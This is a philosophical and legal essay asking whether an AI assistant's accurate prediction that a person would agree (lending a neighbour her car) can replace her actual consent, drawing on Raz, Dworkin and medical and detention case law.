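# Consent as an act that changes rights, and whether an AI's prediction of agreement can replace it

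## What consent does and what might be predicted

When people consent to an act, they release someone from a duty owed to them, so the act no longer wrongs them in that respect. The IEEE Computer Society's *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018) gives sex, surgery, the use of personal information and the loan of a car as examples. Without consent, the same acts are sexual assault, battery, an invasion of privacy and theft. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a person has to do to make this change. The disagreement now matters in practice because software can predict, sometimes quite well, whether a particular person would agree to something.

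Suppose Ana's neighbour wants to borrow her car for the afternoon, but she is in a meeting with her phone off. The AI assistant that manages her messages and calendar predicts that she would say yes. It has predicted her answers to 100 earlier requests before she was asked, and 98 of those predictions matched what she then said. The car keys hang in a hallway that the neighbour can reach. If he takes the car, does he wrong her?

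### Claims, duties and waivers

The usual vocabulary for such a case comes from Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist who broke rights down into simple parts. These definitions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*. A has a *claim* that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. A has a *privilege*, or permission, to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. A has a *power* if and only if A can change her own or another person's claims, permissions and so on. B has an *immunity* when A cannot change B's claims, permissions and so on.

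Owning a car involves all four. Ana has a permission to drive her car. She has a claim against everyone else, including the neighbour, that they leave it alone, and each of them has a duty to her to do so. She has the powers to waive that claim for someone, to give it up altogether by abandoning the car, and to transfer it by selling the car. She also has an immunity, because other people cannot ordinarily waive, give up or transfer her claim on her behalf.

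When Ana lends her neighbour her car for the afternoon, she waives her claim against him for that time. His duty to leave the car alone disappears for the afternoon, and he is permitted to use it. Her claims against other people remain. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) uses the term "permissive consent" for consent of this kind, which releases people from duties. Many philosophers, following Joseph Raz, consider it a normative power, which is an ability to change rights, duties or permissions by an act done in order to change them.

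In Hohfeld's terms, Ana has the power to waive her claim, and her immunity means that neither the neighbour nor the software assistant can waive it for her. The assistant's forecast is only a statement about Ana, but it could still help the neighbour in two ways. It could be good evidence that she has used her power. Alternatively, the predicted fact, that she would agree, could itself give him permission without a waiver, but we would then need an account of how it does so.

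Consent creates only a narrow permission. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, begins with a man who needs a car to catch a flight. The owner's consent removes his obligation not to take the car, but taking it might still be wrong all things considered if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family will struggle for days without a car. Similarly, if Ana's neighbour has her consent to drive her car but has drunk most of a bottle of wine, he still has the same duties to other people on the road. He also still owes Ana reasonable care with her property.

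Suppose instead that he takes the car without asking, drives well, fills the tank and parks in the same spot before the meeting ends. Ana is no worse off and never finds out. Most people will think he still wronged her. So showing that the loan was harmless, sensible or good for the neighbourhood does not help the assistant's case. The wrong is the use of her car without her release, and a defence of the assistant has to show that something removed that wrong.

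A yes releases someone only if it is valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent in medicine comes from a person who has the capacity to decide, has enough information and chooses voluntarily. Similar conditions apply to lending a car. In the Legal Theory Lexicon's *Consent* (2004), a guide for law students, Ben lets Alice take his new car on a two-week road trip when he is extremely drunk and she knows it. His consent may be invalid, and he may be entitled to demand the car back. Ana's consent could also be invalid if the neighbour lied about where he was going or threatened her. A threat would leave her with less than she is entitled to, whereas an offer to wash the car in return would leave her with more. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), adds that the person must intend to change the moral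 relation between the two of them, and that the content must be acceptable, which rules out agreeing to become a slave.

These conditions make the assistant's job harder. If Ana always gives in to this neighbour because she is afraid of him, the assistant could learn the pattern and correctly predict that she will say yes, but her yes would not release him from any duty.

### Four facts about Ana

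"She'd be fine with it" is the sort of thing people say when they are about to borrow something. The phrase is loose enough to cover at least four claims, and a prediction might concern any of them:

1. Ana has already agreed to lend the car.
2. Ana has privately decided to allow it and has told nobody.
3. Ana would agree if the neighbour asked.
4. Ana will approve when she finds out.

An assistant might infer that someone has already agreed. For example, Ana may have told the neighbour last week that he could have the car on certain afternoons, and he cannot remember whether today was one of them. The assistant infers that it was. If that is correct, Ana gave him permission last week, and the assistant's role is roughly that of a witness. The remaining worry is that she has changed her mind since. In medicine, a capable patient's present refusal normally makes an intervention impermissible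 even if she repeatedly consented to it before, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent.

A private decision is a present state of mind. Suppose that nobody discussed the car last week, but this morning Ana saw a truck tow the neighbour's car away, thought "he can have mine today", and went into her meeting without telling him. Philosophers disagree about whether her decision alone releases him from his duty not to take her car. According to Renzo, one side holds that consent is complete once the right mental state exists, and the other that the person must also communicate it or at least try to.

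The Legal Theory Lexicon separates affective states, such as desires, from volitional ones, such as choices, and a person can have one without the other. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, points out that someone can consent to eating at a friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to eat at his own. Conversely, Ana might very much want her neighbour to get where he is going, but decide against lending him her car because her insurance covers only her. An accurate prediction of her goodwill would not show whether she would agree to lend it.

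On most afternoons, Ana has not thought about the neighbour at all, so there is no agreement in her history or decision in her mind for an assistant to detect. The assistant can only predict that she would agree if he asked. That conditional is not clearly true or false until more is specified, such as when he asks and what he says. She would say yes at one o'clock but no at three, after her mother has rung to ask for a lift to the hospital. She might agree if he mentioned a trip to the shops and refuse if he mentioned the motorway. His question might also make her think of the insurance, in which case her answer would depend on deliberation that has not happened yet.

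Later approval depends on how things turn out. Suppose a tree falls on Ana's parking space while the car is away. She is delighted that the car was gone, but she can still say, without contradiction, that he should have asked and that she would have refused. Or suppose she would have agreed at once, but the car comes home with a scraped door and she is furious. What she would have said at one o'clock doesn't determine how she feels in the evening, or the reverse. The encyclopedia's entry on informed consent describes a medical version with higher stakes, in which patients refuse treatment even though reliable algorithms or large language models predict that such patients will be glad to have had it.

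Chwang defends the idea that consent can come after the act, which Gerald Dworkin had suggested for parents and children under the name "future-oriented consent". But Chwang does not equate this consent with approval or gratitude. He imagines a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river when, unknown to both, a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad of the result and still seek compensation for the soaked belongings. For Chwang, consent after the act is an attitude of not minding, which he explains as giving up any demand for compensation.

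One objection to relying on later consent is that the person may die before giving it. Chwang answers that bad luck can undermine prior consent too, since a meddler might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed. Both kinds of consent depend on luck if we judge acts by the actual facts, and neither does if we judge them by reasonable expectations. The parallel seems imperfect, because the surgeon is wrong about something that was already settled when she operated and that a further check might have uncovered. Ana does not yet have the attitude she will have this evening, so no check this afternoon could uncover it.

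Renzo has a more basic reason for denying that anyone can consent to past conduct. If Ana could give or revoke consent at will after the event, the neighbour's act could switch between permissible and impermissible indefinitely, and he could not even try to respect her decision. On that view, all she can do in the evening is forgive him for having wronged her.

As the case is described, the assistant has been right 98 times about what Ana says when someone asks her. Its record is therefore evidence about what she would say if asked, but it does not directly support forecasts of her unspoken decisions or of how she will feel tonight.

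*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied whether software can predict which requests for personal data a user will allow. To guess the user's decision about a request, the researchers gave a language model the user's demographics, other self-reported information and history of permission decisions. Each entry in the history recorded the query, the type of data, the tool that requested it and what the user decided. For the same purpose, they also explored collaborative filtering, which borrows information from users who make similar decisions. This method represents the user and the request as two lists of numbers and multiplies them together into a score for how likely the user is to grant the request. It then predicts "allow" if the score reaches a threshold and "deny" otherwise.

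Predictions that are good on average can still be wrong for a particular kind of request. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey by Wu and colleagues in which 203 participants imagined training a personal assistant in the year 2049 and rated what it could share on a four-point scale from always to never. The same person would approve the use of location data, for example, for one app and purpose but not for another. Ana's 100 requests may have been mostly about meeting times and parcels, so a good average across them may not apply to a different kind of request.

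It also matters which two predictions were wrong. Suppose Ana agreed to 90 of the requests and refused 10, and both errors were predictions of yes. Then 90 of the assistant's 92 predictions of yes were correct, but anyone who acted on them would have overridden 2 of Ana's 10 refusals, which are the cases in which her claim restricted what others could do.

### Predicted consent and other kinds

Predicted consent is someone else's forecast that a person would or will agree. Several older terms sound similar but mean something different.

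Implied consent, also called tacit consent, is real consent without an explicit statement. Simmons's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as consent through acts or omissions that amount to a morally significant choice, made when the choice is clear and nobody is applying pressure. A patient who sees the nurse coming with a syringe and does not protest has, by convention, consented. Ana also consents if her neighbour points at the car with raised eyebrows and she tosses him the keys. If she is sitting in a meeting, unaware of any request, her silence is not a choice and so is not consent.

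Presumed consent is a legal or moral rule that lets others act on what a person would probably want when nobody can ask them. Doctors appeal to it when they treat unconscious patients in an emergency, and policymakers have extended the term to schemes that allow organ donation after death unless the person opted out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the phrase can mean that the patient presumably did consent, which critics reasonably call a fiction, or that the patient presumably would have consented if capable of deciding. A prediction might help someone apply such a rule, but the rule needs a separate justification. It also probably does not cover Ana, because someone can ask her when her meeting ends in an hour.

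Hypothetical consent is consent that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. Simmons distinguishes three kinds: what fully rational people would consent to, what real people could or would have consented to if pressed, and what real people would have consented to had they been able. He accepts only the third as a genuine justification by consent, and his example is the treatment of an unconscious injured person. Hypothetical consent is a supposed fact about Ana, while predicted consent is a belief or an output about that fact. Ana might be willing to agree without anyone having predicted it, and the assistant's prediction that she would agree might be wrong.

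Proxy consent comes from another person who has authority to decide. If Ana told her sister to handle the car while she is away, the sister's yes would release the neighbour even if Ana herself would have refused. A proxy differs in this way from a forecaster, whose yes is mistaken if Ana would have refused. Renzo observes that nobody can consent to the taking of someone else's car without delegation or some other authorisation. Ana's assistant has a good record of guessing her answers, but so far she has not given it any authority to answer for her.

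Suppose the neighbour wants to take Ana's car. She may have agreed last week, or she may have decided this morning to let him. Perhaps she would agree if he could ask her, or will be pleased when she hears that he took it. Which of these facts, if any, would give him permission?

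## The 1970s: normative powers and the case against hypothetical agreement

One answer is that only actual consent gives the neighbour permission, because consent is something Ana has to do. Much of the case for it dates from the early 1970s. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how people can change what others owe them by choosing to. Ronald Dworkin argued that an agreement someone would have made, but didn't, is not binding.

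### Acts that change duties

Both drew on philosophers' recent interest in what people do by speaking. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use some sentences to act rather than to describe. A person who says "I do" at the right point in a wedding is getting married, and a person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is betting. Austin called such utterances *performatives*. They are neither true nor false, but they can fail, as when the groom already has a wife. Austin also denied that "I promise" reports a promise already made inwardly. Someone who says it without intending to keep his word has still promised.

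Neil MacCormick and Raz (1972), in *Voluntary Obligations and Normative Powers*, debated how acts like these create obligations. MacCormick's legal examples were an auctioneer who sells a lot by declaring it sold and a husband who, in some legal systems, divorces his wife by telling her so. Both acts work only if the law gives the speaker the power to do them, so an auctioneer in a country without private ownership could not sell anything by saying "sold".

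Raz asked what makes any act, spoken or not, the exercise of a power. Hohfeld had defined a legal power roughly as voluntary control over a legal change, which Raz thought too broad. People who commit crimes make themselves liable to punishment, and people who move to another town acquire new rights and duties, but neither group is exercising a legal power. Adding that the person must intend the legal change doesn't help, because some people commit crimes in order to go to prison, and others make binding contracts without understanding the legal consequences.

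Raz's solution was to ask why the act makes the change. *Do We Have Normative Powers?* (Chang, 2020) quotes Raz's definition from *Practical Reason and Norms*, first published in 1975. An act exercises a normative power if and only if people recognise it as making a normative change because, perhaps among other reasons, we can expect people generally to perform acts of this type only when they want the change. This explains why so many powers work through signatures and ceremonies. Signing a deed has almost no effects apart from the legal ones, so hardly anyone would do it for another purpose.

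In a later manuscript, which Chang also quotes, Raz said more simply that an act exercises a normative power if it makes or prevents a normative change because it is desirable, all things considered, that the person be able to do so by that act. He had similarly said in 1972 that promises bind because it is desirable that people can bind themselves and give rights to others if they wish.

By contrast, if Ana falls ill, her neighbour may have a duty to help her, but the duty arises from something that happened to her. Even a deliberate act can change people's duties without being an exercise of a normative power. In one of Raz's examples, a man slaps someone in the face and so incurs a duty to apologise and compensate him. That duty exists because of the harm, not because people ought to have a way of giving themselves duties to apologise. But when Ana says "take the car", her words release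 the neighbour because it is good for her to be able to release people from duties about her car when she chooses. Raz was writing about promises, vows and authority, but his test applies fairly easily to consent.

Raz also required that the act make the change normatively and not just causally. He might be able to get his wife to give him all her property, but only she has the power to give it. He might persuade everyone in his ward to vote for him and still have only one vote. So if Ana's assistant nagged her until she agreed to lend the car, it would have caused her to use her power without having that power itself. To explain the distinction, Pruss (2022) suggests in a blog post, *Normative powers*, that uttering a promise is part of what being obligated consists in, so the utterance doesn't cause the obligation as a separate event.

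A person can also have a power without the right to use it. According to Raz, a thief in many countries has the power to sell stolen goods in the open market, but not the right. Similarly, if Ana had promised her sister the car for the afternoon, she would wrong her sister by lending it to the neighbour, but her yes would still release him from his duty to Ana.

Raz's disagreement with MacCormick bears directly on predictions. MacCormick thought we could explain promises without normative powers. On his account, a promise is a statement about what the speaker will do, meant to be taken as an invitation to rely on him, and the hearer's reliance creates the obligation. Raz replied with a case in which John wants to know whether he can count on a lift to town. Harry says he will almost certainly offer one and that John would be wise to rely on it, but adds that he isn't promising anything. Harry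 has deliberately encouraged John to rely on him, yet he hasn't bound himself.

Harry has given John a forecast of his own behaviour, and probably a good one. Ana could do the same by telling her neighbour, "I'd almost certainly say yes if you asked me this afternoon, but I haven't decided, so ask me then." He would have a prediction from the person who knows her best, but not yet permission. If Ana's own prediction does not give him permission, it is hard to see how the same prediction from her assistant could.

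### Consent as evidence

A rival idea is that consent matters only as evidence. On this view, the loan is permissible because Ana wants the neighbour to have the car, or because lending it is good for her. Her yes is usually the best sign of this. A reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2008) whether knowing beyond reasonable doubt that someone wants an act would be the same as having their consent.

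Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, illustrates this kind of role with the example of Christians who ask themselves what Jesus would do. They can treat the answer as evidence, even conclusive evidence, of what is right without believing that an act is right because Jesus would do it. In the same way, Ana's yes could be excellent evidence that the loan is all right without making it all right.

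If this were the whole story, a good enough prediction would do. Suppose that 5 of every 100 times Ana says yes, she is only being polite and would rather keep the car. Her yes is then a correct sign of what she wants 95% of the time. An assistant that had learned to spot the polite answers might be right in 98% of the cases in which it predicted that she wanted to lend the car. The neighbour would do better to consult the assistant than to ask Ana. (The assistant described earlier has a record of predicting what she says, so it would repeat her polite answers along with the sincere ones.)

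The evidence view has stranger results when she refuses. Suppose that the assistant puts the chance that she wants to lend the car at 97%, and this estimate is well founded. The neighbour asks her anyway, and she says no. Suppose also that she says no in 10% of the cases in which she does want to lend it, because she is tired or cross, and in 90% of the cases in which she doesn't. The chance that she wants to lend it is now

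$$\frac{0.97 \times 0.10}{0.97 \times 0.10 + 0.03 \times 0.90} \approx 0.78.$$

Ana's refusal makes it less likely that she wants him to have the car, but she probably still does. If her answer is only evidence, he can treat it as misleading and drive off. Most people would think he has misunderstood what a refusal is. Once she has refused, he is not allowed to take the car, even if he is right that she was just in a bad mood.

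Defenders of normative powers have a general explanation of what has gone wrong. Neil Manson, in *Permissive consent* (2016), describes the power to consent as discretionary. People may use it on a whim, for selfish or cruel reasons, or against their own best interests. Suppose Ana lends her car to a near stranger because she likes his hat, and then has to walk home in the rain. Her yes is poor evidence that the loan was good for her, but he still doesn't wrong her by taking the car. This fits Raz's notion of a *content-independent* justification, which he illustrates with a father who tells his teenage son to be home by midnight. If parents have authority over such things, the son has a reason to be home by then whether or not midnight is a sensible time. Similarly, Ana's yes releases the stranger whether or not the loan is sensible.

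The example of the whim is a good objection to the view that consent is evidence of what is good for a person. It is a weaker objection to the view that consent is evidence of what the person wants, because defenders of that view can reply that people want to act on their whims, at least at the time. But people also consent to things they don't want, as the diner does when he agrees to his friend's favourite restaurant. Manson notes that consenting can be the least bad of a poor set of options.

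If valid consent has to be autonomous, there is also a limit to how whimsical it can be. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, a talk abstract from the University of Oxford, presents the autonomy requirement as the received view in moral philosophy and bioethics, and describes autonomy as involving rational choices based on a person's own values. It distinguishes having the capacity for such choices from using it on a particular occasion. In a series of studies it reports, ordinary people considered consent valid so long as the person had the capacity. This is evidence about how people use the concept, and they could be wrong about the ethics, but it fits the idea that Ana may lend her car for a silly reason.

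A very good assistant might learn to predict whims too, for example by knowing that Ana has a weakness for hats. So the case for normative powers should hold even if people are predictable. It depends on the claim that the decision is Ana's to make, and that the duty stays in place until she makes it. David Owens later argued that such control is worth having because people have an interest in the power itself.

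### Are there any normative powers?

Ruth Chang asks whether we have normative powers, which she takes to be capacities to create reasons by willing. She thinks they would be interesting mainly because they would make some of our reasons "up to us". A traveller has a reason to swerve if a boulder falls onto his path, and a reason to make amends if he punches someone in the nose. For Chang, a genuine normative power would have to create reasons in a different way from these events.

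She argues that the usual explanations fail this test. Social rules cannot create reasons by themselves. Thieves may have a rule against informing on each other, but that doesn't give them a reason to follow it. A principle that anyone who promises to do something has a reason to do it doesn't distinguish promising from punching, because it is also true that anyone who punches someone has a reason to make amends. Nor does choice distinguish them, because people can choose whether to punch someone and whom to punch, just as they can choose whether to promise and what to promise. Both acts also give people new options. After punching someone, for example, the attacker can make amends by fetching an ice pack or paying for surgery.

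Chang also has two objections to Raz's later definition, under which a power exists only when it is good overall that people have it. First, if people made enough abusive promises, there would be no power to promise. Second, nobody can know in advance how people will use a power, so nobody could know whether it exists. The second objection seems to require more certainty than we usually have about what is good overall. We can reasonably think that people are better off being able to lend their cars, even though some loans will go badly.

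Chang argues that we do have some normative powers, but unusual ones. When the reasons in a choice cannot be measured on a single numerical scale, a person can make something a reason by committing to its being one. Chang compares this to inventing a word and stipulating what it means. The commitment requires no communication. She contrasts her view with the standard one, on which a rational agent only recognises reasons and responds to them. She remarks that AI might well count as a rational agent on the standard view if it could learn from a large enough database of reasons and responses. If Chang is right, an assistant could know every reason Ana has at noon and still miss one that she creates at one o'clock.

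Chang objects that the ordinary explanations make consent too much like other events that change our reasons, but consent is still necessary on those explanations. A principle that a traveller should swerve when a boulder is in his path doesn't apply just because a boulder would have been there if it had rained harder. Likewise, if the relevant principle is that the neighbour may take the car when Ana consents, a prediction that she would consent does not satisfy it. Anyone relying on the prediction needs to defend another principle, on which her being disposed to agree is enough. Doubts about normative powers are compatible with such a principle but do not support it.

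### Dworkin's painting

The best-known argument against relying on what people would have agreed to comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes this as a hypothetical perspective on justice that takes the form of a general agreement among the members of a society. Rawls argued that the parties would choose the largest political liberty compatible with the same liberty for everyone, and would permit only inequalities that benefited the worst off.

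In *The Original Position* (1973), Ronald Dworkin asked why, even if Rawls was right about what people would choose in the original position, that should matter to us, who never made such a choice. (Gerald Dworkin, who suggested the idea of future-oriented consent, is a different person.) An actual contract is a reason for holding people to its terms even if they misjudged their interests when they signed it. But Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all," rather than a weaker version of an actual one.

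In one of Dworkin's examples, two poker players discover halfway through a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player says, "You would have agreed to this rule if I'd suggested it before we started." That may be true, but according to Dworkin it adds nothing of substance to the argument that the rule is fair. If the second player can rebut that argument, he isn't bound by an agreement he never made.

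He might also have agreed for a reason unrelated to fairness, such as being so keen to play that he would have accepted any rule the other player insisted on. Dworkin replies that such a player was lucky nobody insisted. Similarly, Ana's assistant might correctly predict that she would lend the car if the neighbour asked, because he is persistent and she wants to get back to her meeting. Her yes would be valid, since this sort of persistence isn't a threat, but she can be glad that he hasn't asked.

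The painting example adds a change in what the owner knows. On Monday, a man doesn't know what his painting is worth and would have sold it for $100 if a buyer had offered. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. On Wednesday the buyer asks a court to make him sell it for $100, because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Dworkin thinks this is plainly a bad argument. The owner may be lucky that nobody made the offer, but that doesn't justify forcing him to sell now.

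Better prediction cannot repair the buyer's argument, which would fail even if a perfectly reliable computer confirmed that the owner would have accepted his offer on Monday. The buyer and owner never actually exchanged promises. If the buyer had made the offer on Monday and the owner had accepted, he would have had a contract, and the owner's discovery on Tuesday would ordinarily have come too late.

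Dworkin also uses the example to separate two senses of a person's interest. Betting on the horse with the best odds is in someone's *antecedent* interest even if the horse loses, while betting on the winner is in his *actual* interest even if the bet was foolish. Before a race, someone holding a ticket on a longshot might have an antecedent interest in selling it for twice what he paid. It doesn't follow that another person may take the ticket for that sum when the longshot is about to win. Similarly, a prediction that the loan was in Ana's interest at noon could be correct even if the loan was no longer in her interest by three.

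This shows that the fact that someone would have agreed under earlier conditions does not entitle anyone to override his refusal now. Dworkin's poker example supports a broader claim, that hypothetical agreement is never an extra reason and only draws attention to other reasons. Enoch, who later argued that hypothetical consent does sometimes count, states the case against it in terms of normative powers. A runner doesn't get the medal because she would have won under other conditions, and a power likewise has its normal effect only when someone uses it.

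It is less clear that the objection defeats Rawls, and Enoch is not sure it is fair to him. As Dworkin himself points out, Rawls called the agreement purely hypothetical and said it should interest us because we do in fact accept its conditions. The objection still changed how philosophers used such agreements. Fox (2014) writes in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract* that social contract theorists after Dworkin used them mainly to justify principles and avoided the question of how people come to be bound.

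The neighbour's case differs from the buyer's in two ways that the argument doesn't address. First, the buyer wants to oblige the painting's owner to hand it over for good, while the neighbour only wants to be released from his own duty for an afternoon. An argument that hypothetical agreement cannot bind someone might not show that it cannot release someone else. Second, the owner refuses on Wednesday, after learning something new, whereas Ana hasn't refused and her assistant's forecast is about this afternoon.

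To test the second gap, suppose the buyer had let himself into the house on Monday while the owner was out, taken the painting and left $100 on the table. The owner would have accepted the offer that day, knowing what he knew then. Most of us would still call this theft. The change between Monday and Wednesday can't explain the wrong, because the buyer took the painting before anything changed. The explanation has to be that the painting was the owner's to sell and he hadn't sold it, which is the argument from normative powers again.

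Dworkin allowed exceptions to his objection. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, he thought, the fact that the man would consent to a transfusion is important in justifying it, even if the man later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. His reason was that the patient's will was inclined towards the decision at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor made it, so the patient "lost nothing by not being consulted", because he would have consented. As it stands, that reason doesn't depend on the patient being unable to answer. It therefore seems to cover the neighbour who takes Ana's car at one o'clock, if she would have said yes then, unless she loses something simply because he didn't ask.

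## 1972 to 2013: courts and the claim that someone would have agreed

Dworkin thought that an unconscious man loses nothing when a doctor gives him a transfusion he would have agreed to. Many defendants have made a similar argument in court, saying that they did not get proper consent but would have got it if they had asked properly. A court that believes such a defendant must still decide whether he did nothing wrong, did wrong but has a good excuse, or wronged the other person without leaving her worse off. In the last case, he might owe her little or no money.

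### Actual and imputed consent

Courts and lawmakers sometimes say that a person "consented" when she made no choice. Peter Westen, in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases* (2004), calls this *imputed* consent and contrasts it with *actual* consent. A woman actually consents to sex when she chooses it for herself, whether in her mind, in what she says and does, or both. Westen describes imputed consent as a legal fiction, in which lawmakers treat her as if she had made that choice while competent, informed and free.

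His examples show that the fiction can treat a woman as consenting even when she refuses. When he wrote, some jurisdictions still had a marital rape exemption, under which a woman who married was deemed to consent to later sex with her husband. The exemption protected him whether she actually consented or refused. In other jurisdictions, a woman who freely began intercourse was deemed to consent until it ended, even if she emphatically changed her mind partway through.

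In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (2005) reviews Westen's book *The Logic of Consent* and sets out his three kinds of imputed consent. A hockey player who steps onto the rink "constructively" consents to the game's common fouls, even if he has never thought about them. Someone who knowingly runs a risk, such as a small chance of blindness from laser surgery, counts as consenting to the harm if it occurs. Westen calls this "informed consent", but the term usually means something else in medicine. An unconscious accident victim "hypothetically" consents to a blood transfusion if her doctors reasonably believe that she would have agreed had she been conscious and able to assess her situation.

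The accident victim's imputed consent depends on a prediction that she would have agreed. If her doctors reasonably believe this, they have a defence even if she would have refused.

Suppose Ana's town creates a similar fiction by passing a bylaw that treats owners as having agreed to a loan whenever an approved assistant is 95% confident that they would agree. Ana's neighbour could then lawfully take the car. His legal permission would come from the bylaw, which the town would have to justify to the owners who would have said no. Calling that permission "consent" would wrongly suggest that those owners had made the decision themselves.

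### Patients nobody can ask

Emergency treatment is the most familiar case in which doctors go ahead without consent. A US federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, summarised the American rule in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Doctors need not consult a patient who is unconscious or otherwise incapable of consenting if harm from a failure to treat is imminent and outweighs any harm the treatment threatens. They should try to get a relative's consent if there is time. The judges justified this by saying that conferring with the patient is impractical and the stakes are high, and they did not mention what the patient would have said.

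The leading English case is the House of Lords' *F v West Berkshire Health Authority and another* (1989), usually called *Re F*. It concerned the planned sterilisation of a woman who could not consent. No court could consent for her, because the Mental Health Act 1959 had removed that power for adults in her position. Any touching without a lawful excuse can be a battery, so doctors needed another justification for treating such patients. The judges relied on the doctrine of necessity, which allows a doctor to treat a patient who cannot consent if the treatment is in her best interests. On this test, her likely decision could at most be evidence of her interests.

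German law gives the patient's likely decision a larger role. Section 630d of the Civil Code, part of a set of rules on patients' rights that took effect in 2013, requires doctors to obtain consent before any treatment. If the patient cannot give it, they must ask someone with authority to decide for her, unless she has a living will that already permits or prohibits the measure. When treatment cannot wait and they cannot obtain consent in time, they may go ahead if this is in line with what the translation provided by the Federal Ministry of Justice calls the patient's "putative intent". The German phrase, which appears in a presentation on the law by AWMF, an association of medical societies, is more naturally translated as her "presumed will".

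The difference matters when a patient would refuse treatment that would benefit her. Suppose an unconscious woman needs a transfusion to survive, and her doctor knows that she objects to transfusions on religious grounds. He cannot rely on the emergency provision in section 630d, because it requires the treatment to match her presumed will. The American rule, as the judges in *Canterbury* summarised it, does not require this, although other rules may protect her.

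In Germany, a forecast of the patient's decision therefore helps to create a permission, but only when treatment is urgent and consent cannot be obtained in time. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not allow a surgeon to operate without consent on a patient who is awake in the next room. Enoch discussed in 2017 whether presumed will deserves this role morally.

Suppose Ana's case resembled an emergency. A water main bursts and her street starts to flood. Her phone is off, so the neighbour cannot reach her in time, and he moves her car uphill, as she would obviously want him to.

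### What disclosure would have changed

Most patients can answer for themselves, and they more often complain that a doctor asked without telling them enough. The plaintiff in *Canterbury* was nineteen when Dr Spence performed a laminectomy, an operation on the spine. The plaintiff became paralysed afterwards, and testified that Spence had not mentioned any risk. Spence testified that paralysis can be expected in 1% of laminectomies.

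The judges held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding on the treatment. A doctor who breaks this duty is liable for negligence only if the undisclosed risk materialises and harms the patient, and if disclosing it would have led to a decision against the treatment. The judges wrote that a patient who would have gone ahead anyway "obviously has no complaint".

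The judges were asking what caused the injury, although their reasoning sounds like Dworkin's remark about the transfusion. Spence's silence contributed to Canterbury's paralysis only if Canterbury would have refused the operation had he been warned.

They asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided with the relevant information, rather than relying on the patient to say what he would have done. They thought his answer after an injury is hardly more than a guess, and that hindsight and bitterness may affect it. His testimony is relevant but should not dominate.

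Suppose surgeons fail to warn 1,000 patients about a 1% risk of paralysis. About 990 of them come through safely and have no negligence claim over the missing warning, although they knew no more than the other 10. If one patient in ten would have refused after a warning, we would expect a warning to have saved about one of the 10 paralysed patients. But if a prudent person would have accepted the risk, that patient will probably lose her case too. This is uncomfortable, because the same judges said that patients are free to decide about treatment for any reason that appeals to them.

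A good forecast of each patient's choice, recorded before the operation, could not be influenced by the injury, so courts would have less reason to rely on a hypothetical prudent person. The forecast could show that the surgeon's silence made no difference to what happened, but not that the patient had authorised the operation.

The judges in *Canterbury* kept these two issues apart. They repeated an earlier observation that an unauthorised operation is a battery, and that uninformed consent does not give the surgeon the necessary authority. Canterbury had missed the one-year limit for suing for battery, but the limit for negligence was three years. His negligence claim survived because he also had an interest in not being injured by a doctor's careless failure to inform him, and what he would have decided mattered to that claim. In *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978), the D.C. Circuit rejected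 an argument that a later case had overruled *Canterbury*.

### Lumba's one pound

In *Walumba Lumba (Congo) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered a similar claim about a decision to detain people. Two foreign nationals who had served prison sentences challenged their detention by the Home Secretary, who had a statutory power to detain them but had used it in breach of public law duties. The government argued that the Home Secretary could and would have detained them even if everyone had followed the rules.

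A majority of the nine judges held that this made no difference to liability and that the detention was false imprisonment. Lords Phillips, Brown and Rodger dissented. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011), the majority instead took what would have happened into account when setting damages. The men would have spent the same time in detention anyway, so they had suffered no loss, and the UK Supreme Court awarded them £1 each. Lords Hope and Walker and Lady Hale thought the award too small. The court sent back to the High Court the separate question of whether Lumba's detention had lasted longer than was reasonable.

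Two months later, the UK Supreme Court (2011) took the same approach in the case of Kambadzi, another foreign national prisoner. Officials had failed to review his detention as required. The detention was unlawful during the periods without a review, but his damages would be nominal if officials would have kept him detained even with the reviews.

The hypothetical decision in *Lumba* was the minister's, not the prisoners', so the case is not about consent. It is still a useful comparison for anyone who thinks of consent as a normative power, because the minister held a power that could have made the detention lawful. The minister would have used it properly if the need to do so had been clear, but the majority held that this did not make the detention lawful. A court that followed *Lumba* closely would hold Ana's neighbour liable and make him pay her £1.

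The comparison is imperfect because the government in *Lumba* was relying on its own hypothetical decision against the people it had detained. Judges have special reasons to be strict about this argument, since an official can always say that he would have followed the rules. The neighbour is relying on what Ana herself would have decided, which gives him a somewhat better case than the minister had. *Lumba* shows that judges can separate the wrong from the loss, but it doesn't settle whether they should do so when the victim would have agreed.

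### The German defence

Under section 630h of the German Civil Code, doctors must prove that they obtained consent and provided the required information. If the information was inadequate, they may assert that the patient would still have consented if they had informed her properly. Lawyers call this the defence of hypothetical consent.

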